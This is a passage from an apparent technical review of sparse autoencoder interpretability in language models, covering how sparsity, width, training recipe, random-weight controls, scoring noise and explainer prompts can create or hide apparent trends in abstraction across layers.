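Sparsity could produce a layer trend if layers differ in how many concepts are active at once. Suppose an early layer has either a or b present, but never both, while a later layer has the mix in the worked example. With one active latent per input, the early layer's autoencoder would learn separate latents for a and b, and the later layer's would merge them, so polysemanticity would rise with depth. With two active latents per input, both autoencoders would learn separate latents and the trend would disappear.

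The idea that layers differ in this way predates most public autoencoders. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) applied sparse coding, an older technique with the same aim as sparse autoencoders, to every layer of four small BERT models. Counting the active directions proved unreliable in simulations, so the paper used a measure that also accounts for how strongly each direction is active. When the reconstruction is perfect, this measure is roughly the sum of the activation strengths divided by the largest one. Strengths of 4, 2 and 2 would give a value of 2, although three directions are active.

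By this measure, the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token's vector, was the sparsest. Activations generally became less sparse with depth, then sparser again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that deeper layers detect more high-level concepts and that the last ones keep only what the model needs to predict the next token. BERT, however, learns to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. The measure can also rise without any new concepts. For example, strengths of 4, 4 and 4 would give 3 instead of 2.

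Evidence from newer models is mixed. Minegishi and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty at every layer of GPT-2 Small, so the rise in L0 in its deeper layers suggests that more concepts are active there. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the most accurate first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and of 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. They warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best value also varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a best L0 of about 200 at both layer 5 and layer 12 of the same model, which is evidence against a rise with depth. Both layers are in the first half of the model, however, so the best L0 could still change in later layers.

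The best L0 also seems to depend on the task. It was below 100 for first letters and about 200 for the more varied probing tasks. An L0 that gives clean latents for spelling may therefore be too low for other concepts, and the best L0 may change with depth if the mix of concepts does.

Llama Scope has an L0 of about 50 at every layer, so its latents would mix concepts most in the layers where the most concepts are active. If the BERT pattern also holds for Llama, those are the middle layers. According to Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, Gemma Scope's default autoencoder with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 has an L0 of 80, and other versions range from 22 to 445. Researchers often choose different values at different layers. The examples in Chanin and colleagues' paper come from autoencoders with an L0 of 105 at layer 0 and 59 at layer 3, so a difference between those layers could come from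 depth or from the much lower L0.

A direct check would be to repeat a layer comparison at several L0 values, such as 50, 100 and 200. If explanations gain components with depth at every value, one badly chosen L0 can't be the cause of the trend. Gemma Scope already has most of the autoencoders this would need.

### Single-token latents in six models

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares different autoencoders layer by layer, covering 3.9 million latents for six language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It looks for latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "climb", "climbed" and "climber". These are the least abstract latents, and researchers can compare latents for the same word in different autoencoders because the word is known.

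The paper's first method for finding them uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. The second-highest activation must be at least 30 percent below the highest, at least 60 percent of the tokens must be the same word, and the top token must be a complete word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents qualified, with 331 (91 percent) in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1. No later layer had more than four. The latents also changed most between layers 0 and 1, with 87 percent of those in layer 0 having no close match in layer 1. The paper attributes this to layer 0 representing which token is present, before attention brings in information from other positions.

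The count behind this apparently very steep rise in abstraction depends heavily on the definition. Without the requirement that the token be a complete word, the total would be 4,227 instead of 364. The 364 latents are only about 0.1 percent of the latents in the GPT-2 Small autoencoders.

#### The gap between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

By the same method, single-token latents were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1-8B. This ratio is based on very few latents. The paper gets each percentage by dividing the total for all layers by the width of one layer, so Gemma Scope's 0.14 percent is about 23 latents and Llama Scope's percentage is a single latent. The paper also reports that the method works badly on Llama Scope, because converting its autoencoders from TopK to JumpReLU changed their activation patterns.

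A second method compares each latent's decoder direction with the model's input vectors for tokens, without using activations. It counts a latent if that direction is clearly closer to one token's vector than to any other's. This finds 2,872 latents in Llama Scope and 3,759 in Gemma Scope for the 9B model, or 0.27 and 0.55 percent of the latents in each set. These percentages differ by a factor of 2, compared with 46 under the first method.

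The second method accepts only latents whose lead over the next-closest token is in the top 1 percent for their layer, so it can't accept more than 1 percent of any layer's latents. The paper compares autoencoders with eight training recipes at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and concludes that the activation function makes little difference there. The method accepts between 0.92 and 0.99 percent of latents in six of the eight, but these shares may be similar only because they are all close to the 1 percent limit.

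The method can also miss late latents in Llama. It found 328 single-token latents in layer 1 but only one in layer 31, the last. Yet more than half of the latents in that layer passed Liu and Deng's test for output tokens. Llama's output vectors are separate from its input vectors, so a late latent that promotes "York" needn't resemble the input vector for "York". The fall from 328 to 1 therefore doesn't show that Llama's late latents are abstract.

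#### Different autoencoders on the same model

Comparisons on the same base model avoid most of these difficulties. For Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the paper applies its second method to Gemma Scope and to BatchTopK autoencoders trained by an independent developer. The percentages below are shares of each layer's latents, and layer numbering starts at zero.

| Language model | Autoencoder | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
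|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.79% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.79% | 0.98% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 0.54% | 0.86% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.82% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 0.72% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.45% | 0.49% |

In Gemma 2 2B, both sets have fewer single-token latents at layer 18 than at layer 6 and somewhat more again at layer 24, so this part of the trend probably comes from the language model. In Gemma 3 1B, the trend differs between the two sets. The share of single-token latents in Gemma Scope rises after layer 0, then stays high and changes little after the first few layers, while in the BatchTopK set it drops sharply by layer 6 and slowly recovers.

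The autoencoder also affects how much a latent matters to the model's output. In the paper's experiments, switching off a single-token latent usually lowered its token's score more than switching off other latents of similar strength. The difference was significant in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder set. In Gemma 3 1B, however, it was significant in only 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope, compared with 18 of 25 with BatchTopK.

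In the Gemma models, late latents affect the output most, while early latents mainly disrupt the layers that follow. In Llama, by contrast, the average fall in the token's score was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.11 at layer 30. This difference could come from the language model, the autoencoders, or the second method missing many of Llama's late latents.

#### What the activation function doesn't explain

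Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so its differences from the BatchTopK set could be due to the activation function alone. To examine this, the paper matched latents by token. On average across 627 matched pairs from the two Gemma models, switching off the BatchTopK latent disrupted later layers more than switching off the JumpReLU latent did, and it lowered the token further in the model's ranking of predictions.

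A more controlled comparison used TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders from one developer, with the same width and at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The JumpReLU latents worsened the token's rank by an average of 311 places, compared with 200 for the TopK latents. The paper concludes that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between autoencoder families and that other parts of the training recipe may be responsible.

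The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because BatchTopK and TopK are different methods and the controlled comparison covers only layer 1. The result also depends on whether importance is measured by rank or by score. TopK latents mattered less by rank, but among the same developer's autoencoders, TopK with 25 active latents lowered the token's score by an average of 0.152, compared with about 0.04 for JumpReLU.

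Better evidence comes from two autoencoders for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B that both use the JumpReLU activation function, one from Gemma Scope and one from the independent developer. Switching off a latent typically did much more damage in the independent one, with a median of 2.06 on the paper's logarithmic scale, against 0.51 for Gemma Scope. The paper attributes this difference to Gemma Scope's decoder directions all having length 1.

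Sparsity can also change how important single-token latents seem, but only with some activation functions. When the number of active latents (L0) rose from 25 to 100 in the TopK autoencoders, the average fall in the token's score shrank from 0.152 to 0.036. In the JumpReLU autoencoders, it stayed near 0.04 as L0 rose from 14 to 95.

Switching off a single-token latent left the token's rank within twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of latents in Llama Scope, compared with 62 to 71 percent in most of the Gemma autoencoders. The paper's explanation is that other latents in Llama Scope carry the same information. But the token's score fell by a median of 0.37 in Llama Scope and by less than 0.03 in every Gemma set, so the Llama Scope latents are hardly redundant by that measure.

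The paper's abstract describes this contrast as one between autoencoders on the same base model. But its Llama Scope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and it has no results for other autoencoders on either model. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope therefore also differ in language model, tokenizer, training data, width and conversion to JumpReLU. Even on the same Gemma model, the BatchTopK autoencoders are twice as wide as the Gemma Scope ones. GPT-2's 91 percent in layer 0 isn't comparable with the 3 percent for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, because the GPT-2 figures come from the first detection method and the layer-by-layer Gemma figures come from the second.

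The choice of autoencoder also matters more for some words than for others. The paper reports how many later layers were disrupted by switching off the latent for a given token in Gemma 2 2B. For tokens from code and mathematics, the Gemma Scope and BatchTopK counts were within two layers of each other in 93 percent of pairs. For function words, the counts were that close in only 29 percent of pairs. At layer 22, switching off the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's score by 0.38 in Gemma Scope and by 2.72 in the BatchTopK autoencoder.

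### Width

Width changes which latents exist, as the Brexit example showed, and how reliably they fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on a text similar to those that activate it. For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 activating excerpts and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts without seeing an explanation of the latent. The sensitivity score is the share of these ten texts that activate the latent.

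In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents activated on an average of 92 to 94% of suitable texts in Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and 85 to 87% in those with about a million. This rate, called sensitivity, also fell with width in seven other types of autoencoder. At a fixed width, it rose with L0.

Human raters judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. Bad test texts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. Absorption could explain some of them, since a wider autoencoder has more specific latents that can take over cases from a general one. The latent might also follow a narrower rule than its examples suggest. For example, a latent for falling bank share prices might have 15 examples that seem to be about falling share prices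 in general.

A latent can have low sensitivity even when its explanation scores highly. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the texts similar to their activating texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The explanations described the activating texts well but did not indicate that some similar texts would leave the latents inactive.

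Boggust and colleagues found lower clarity in a wider autoencoder. The explanations may have been too broad, or the latents may have failed to activate on texts that fit their apparent themes. The same two causes could explain why generative accuracy fell with depth in Han and colleagues' results for Gemma and Qwen. Measuring sensitivity at each layer would show how much of that fall comes from the latents rather than the explanations.

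From the Gemma Scope suite, Tian and colleagues tested only autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They also left out rare latents and those that often stopped firing when their excerpts were shortened to about 20 tokens. This removed 51 percent of latents at the smaller width and 79 percent at the larger, so the comparison covers mainly common latents that need little context. Width could have a different effect at other depths. If an early layer holds fewer distinct concepts than a middle one, 65,000 latents would divide them more finely, and its latents could have more exceptions.

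A different problem in narrow autoencoders is that some latents make sense only in combination. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that fire on the same token more often than chance would predict. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, they found eight latents for days of the week, seven of which respond to one day each. The eighth looks like another "Tuesday" latent on its own, but it also fires with the other day latents when the day has no space before it. An accurate explanation of the eighth would be longer than those of the other seven, even though it is in the model's first layer.

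Such groups became smaller and rarer as width increased, both at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. L0 also affected them. In a Gemma autoencoder with an L0 of 80, Clarke and colleagues found latents for phrases such as "some of" and "all of" whose relative activation strengths represent quantities in between. "Many of" activates the "some of" latent more strongly, while "almost all of" activates the "all of" latent more strongly. With an L0 of 22 at the same layer and width, the categories were much more distinct. A training setting can therefore affect whether "many of" appears as a blend of two latents or as its own category.

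### Reconstructing passages instead of tokens

All these autoencoders reconstruct one token's vector at a time, which encourages latents to represent wording and punctuation as well as meaning. *Beyond Token Scale* instead tests training an autoencoder to reconstruct the average of the vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The paper compares this with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder for the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Both have 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time, and were trained on the same billion tokens.

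The paper sampled 1,000 latents at random from each autoencoder to estimate how many represent high-level concepts. A judge that didn't know which autoencoder a latent came from read ten texts that strongly activated it, each from a different document. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain. In the ordinary autoencoder, 17.2 percent of sampled latents were high-level, compared with 34.8 percent in the one trained on chunks. With samples of this size, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

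Averaging over a passage blurs information about individual tokens, so there is less reason to use latents for the word "bank" or a comma. The share of high-level latents rises partly because these token-level latents disappear, so the larger share doesn't mean that the second autoencoder found twice as many of the model's abstract concepts. But the chunk-trained latents do seem to depend less on wording. When the usual verbal cues, such as "wait", were removed, they still detected 66 percent of passages that switch from one approach to another, while the ordinary autoencoder and another token-level one detected less than 5 percent.

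Both cases used the same layer of the same language model, so how abstract a layer's latents are depends partly on what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. The paper tested only layer 21. If training on chunks raises the share of high-level latents by about the same amount at every depth, ordinary autoencoders would understate abstraction but still show the correct trend. If it raises the share much more in the middle layers, where the model has already combined information from many tokens, ordinary autoencoders make the rise in abstraction after the early layers look smaller than it is.

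## Tests of whether the scores reflect the trained language model

A trend across layers could appear with every kind of autoencoder and still be unrelated to what the language model learned. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement on an untrained model. If explanation scores follow the same trend there, it probably comes from the text or the architecture.

### Language models with random weights

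*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model.

| Version | Layer weights | Vectors for input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Random in the same way |
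| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | The model's own before training |
| Control | Trained | New random vector every time a token occurs |

In the control, the word "bank" has a different vector each time it appears, so a latent can't recognise it.

Llama 3.1 70B generated explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing, which tests whether they pick out the right tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the researchers trained an autoencoder at every fourth layer, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance. But in the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random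 one-layer transformers.

A random network can score well because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are concept directions and z lists how strongly each concept is present. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

W x = (W D) z

An autoencoder can still find the concepts because the same few are present at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. The residual stream also keeps each token's original vector in its running sum. In toy experiments, small random networks seemed to make some inputs sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

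A latent for the word "bank" can therefore be real in a random transformer, and its explanation can be correct. The researchers note that an autoencoder might faithfully interpret the simple computation a random network performs. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. They recommend routine comparisons with random models.

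If both models really have token latents, that would explain the high scores, but it would also make a flat score curve hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues found roughly constant detection and fuzzing scores across most layers of Gemma 2 9B. Those scores could result either from latents that never become more than word detectors or from latents that change greatly with depth but that the explainer describes equally well.

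One measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones at later layers. For each latent, the researchers added up its activation on each distinct token in its most activating texts, then calculated the entropy of that distribution. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, whose latents didn't become more complex in later layers. This is good evidence that training makes later latents depend less on single tokens.

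The rise in entropy could mean that latents become more abstract or more polysemantic, because a latent for "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" can have the same entropy as one for four unrelated words. The control had high entropy at every layer because its tokens had no consistent vectors. But the control's explanations scored near chance and the trained model's did not, so the trained model's later latents still have some describable structure.

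It would help to make the same comparison for Boggust and colleagues' component counts. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote longer descriptions for later layers of a randomised Gemma 2 2B, the increase couldn't be due to what Gemma learned.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version had a frozen random decoder and another a frozen random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction started at random and could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

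The main comparison used autoencoders with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents from each autoencoder, then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts per latent. Korznikov and colleagues report overall scores of 0.87 for their partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones, with 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder. They conclude that current measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful latents.

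The soft-frozen autoencoder is less random than it sounds, however. Its decoder directions can take the form

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any perpendicular direction of length 1. If u is a concept's direction, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that concept, nearly twice the interference between neighbours in the pentagon example. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a soft-frozen latent being able to match an arbitrary concept exactly is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out substantial partial alignment.

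The soft-frozen autoencoder's encoder was also free to learn, and an explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the decoder's role by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction. The average explanation score stayed at 0.790. With random weights throughout and the threshold adjusted to keep the same L0, the average fell to 0.694.

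The small difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that explanation scores do not depend on learning at all, but strong evidence that they fail to detect problems in the decoder. A trend in these scores across layers can only describe what activates the latents. Showing that the latents' effects on the model also change with depth requires interventions.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders at layer 19 of the same model. Their tables for the two layers omit explanation scores but include two other measures, averaged over three seeds. The first, sparse probing, here uses only the best latent for each labelled concept. The second, causal editing, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The figures below are for BatchTopK, with random directions drawn evenly from all possible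 ones.

| Autoencoder | Probing, layer 12 | Probing, layer 19 | Editing, layer 12 | Editing, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.509 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.492 |

From the earlier layer to layer 19, probing accuracy rises and editing scores fall in every row, including the one where a random encoder determines when latents fire. Much of the difference between layers therefore seems to come from the activations, which may hold the labelled concepts in a more accessible form at layer 19. If so, the difference still reflects the language model, but the rise in probing accuracy doesn't show that the autoencoder found cleaner latents at the later layer.

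An autoencoder may also miss most of a layer's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated simulated vectors from 3,200 known concepts of widely varying frequency and gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0. Three of the four types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, almost all of them very common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. If the same is true in language models, layer comparisons mostly describe the common concepts at each depth.

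### How large a difference has to be

Explanation scores for the same autoencoder vary from run to run because each run samples different latents and the judge isn't perfectly consistent. Chanin measured this variation for SAEBench by scoring one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times. The autoencoder has about 65,000 latents and comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 1,000 latents per run, the average explanation score was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004. When every run used the same latents, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so sampling caused most of the variation.

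For two scores from single runs, the smallest reliable difference at the 95 percent level is

Δ = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The formula includes √2 because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.78, rather than the 1.96 that would apply if s were known exactly, because s is estimated from only five runs. When s is 0.004, the difference has to be at least 0.016. The standard deviation was similar for middle-layer autoencoders in GPT-2 Small (0.003) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.004). Chanin didn't test early or late layers, where the noise could differ.

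Many layer comparisons use far fewer than 1,000 latents. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the thresholds are as follows.

| Latents per layer | Standard deviation of the score | Smallest reliable difference between two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.16 |

These thresholds are for detection-style scores with a test like SAEBench's. Generative accuracy varies more between latents, so its thresholds are higher. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.010, so the threshold would be 0.028 even with the 1.96 multiplier. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and partly random autoencoders differ by 0.03, barely more than that, in single runs with 200 latents each.

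Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin reports roughly 1.6 s for three runs per autoencoder and 1.0 s for five, but his formula gives 2.3 s and 1.5 s. With 1,000 latents per run, the thresholds are therefore about 0.009 and 0.006.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which form 325 pairs. If no layers differed, testing every pair at a 5 percent error rate would wrongly flag about 16 pairs on average. Comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring layers after seeing the results therefore requires a stricter threshold. A steady trend is easier to establish because every layer contributes to the estimate. With 1,000 latents per layer, a steady rise of only about 0.005 from the first layer to the last would exceed the noise.

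A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested several SAEBench measures against synthetic data with known concepts, but the test couldn't include explanation scores because they need real text. He advises against using two of SAEBench's intervention measures, partly because their scores can fall as an autoencoder trains.

### One autoencoder per layer

Rescoring an autoencoder doesn't show how much the result would change with retraining. To examine this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns several nested sets of latents at once, using three random seeds for each. Differences between the variants were clearly distinguishable from the variation between seeds and training checkpoints on only 7 of 34 measures, and the explanation score wasn't one of them.

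The latents themselves also change with the random seed. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30 percent of their latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that makes this seem less worrying. The latents that vary between seeds contribute little to the reconstruction and together cover similar parts of the activation space each time, so the autoencoders may be learning different axes for the same space.

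Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and matched the latents of the smaller runs one-to-one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents met their strict matching criterion after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Explanation scores didn't consistently rise with more data, and the smaller runs sometimes scored higher. Two autoencoders can therefore have similar average scores even if few of their latents match.

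This is reassuring for layer averages, but it makes individual latents poor evidence of how layers differ. A latent found at layer 20 but not at layer 5 might also be missing from another autoencoder trained at layer 20.

The choice of training data can also shift the averages. Ghosh and colleagues got higher explanation scores in 79 percent of comparisons by training on a deliberately diverse selection of activations instead of a random sample of the same size, although the random sample gave better reconstructions. Scores from suites with different training data are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same layer of the same model.

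A study with one autoencoder per layer has only one sample of the training process per layer, however many latents it scores. Suppose the average explanation score has a standard deviation of 0.010 between retrained autoencoders, on top of the 0.004 from scoring. A difference between two layers would then have to reach about 0.030 to be distinguishable from this variation. Scoring every latent would lower that threshold only to 0.028, but training three autoencoders per layer would lower it to 0.017.

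Each layer has its own independently trained autoencoder, so random seeds alone are unlikely to produce a steady trend over many layers. They could more easily produce a dip at one layer. He and colleagues found a drop at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B that is too large to be scoring noise, but all their explainers described latents from the same autoencoder. Only a second autoencoder trained on that layer would show whether the drop came from an unusual training run.

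### Depth hints in the explainer's prompt

An explainer with access to a latent's layer number can also create a trend across layers. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to explain latents in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. They trained autoencoders at layers 4, 30 and 46 of the model's 48 layers. For each latent, GPT-5.5 received ten activating texts and lists of the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses most.

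The prompt also gave the latent's layer and relative depth. According to the prompt, shallow layers tend to hold surface features such as particular words and local syntax, middle layers hold abstract ones such as reasoning states, and deep layers hold ones that shape the output. It included example labels for each depth, such as "Chinese punctuation" for shallow layers and "step-by-step reasoning" for middle ones. Zhuo and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to treat this information as a tiebreaker and to override it when other evidence was stronger.

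The hint can produce a large trend even if it only settles ambiguous cases. Suppose that at every depth 35 percent of latents clearly follow particular words, 35 percent clearly follow something abstract, and 30 percent could be either. For example, both "the word 'therefore'" and "step-by-step reasoning" fit the examples of a latent that fires on "therefore" in arguments. If the hint settles every ambiguous case, the explainer will give abstract labels to 35 percent of latents in shallow layers and 65 percent in middle layers, although the latents are equally abstract at both depths.

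Explanation scores wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, since both labels could predict the test texts equally well. The hint may still help describe what individual subnetworks specialise in, which was Zhuo and colleagues' aim. They report those labels only for layer 30 and don't use them to argue for a depth trend. But labels from this prompt aren't independent evidence that abstraction peaks in the middle layers, because the explainer was told to expect it.

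A study of depth should leave the layer number out of the explainer's prompt and mix latents from all layers in random order. Researchers could also measure the bias from knowing the layer by giving the explainer false layer numbers and counting how many labels change.

Without the hint, an explainer could still choose labels that sound abstract. In Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders, GPT-4o-mini described one latent as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They picked that example from the best-scoring latents, so it doesn't show how common such labels are. Adding latents from partly random autoencoders to the same blind test would show how often such labels occur without a fully trained autoencoder.

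### A polysemanticity gradient that disappeared

A study of financial data shows that a polysemanticity trend can easily arise from the set-up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer, on stock-market data. To check whether its latents distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets, they scored how evenly each latent fired across the three conditions, from 0 (only one condition) to 1 (all three equally). They called latents above 0.7 polysemantic and those below 0.3 monosemantic.

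An earlier version of the study reported a clear gradient, from 251 polysemantic latents at layer 1 to 66 monosemantic ones at layer 5. Roy and colleagues have withdrawn it. In the revised analysis, which uses continuous measures, the average evenness is between 0.95 and 0.97 at every layer, and hardly any latents are monosemantic.

They attribute the gradient to the thresholds and the original training set-up, but they changed both at once. The original model received some of the data that defined the market conditions as input and was trained partly to predict those conditions, while the revised model had neither advantage. The revised model's counts of polysemantic latents also barely differ between the first layer (68 of 69 active latents) and the last (64 of 67). The thresholds alone therefore probably didn't create the gradient.

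Roy and colleagues also compared the revised model with an untrained one. A classifier identified market conditions with an F1 score of 0.398 using the trained model's latents and 0.364 using the untrained model's. They consider these scores indistinguishable.
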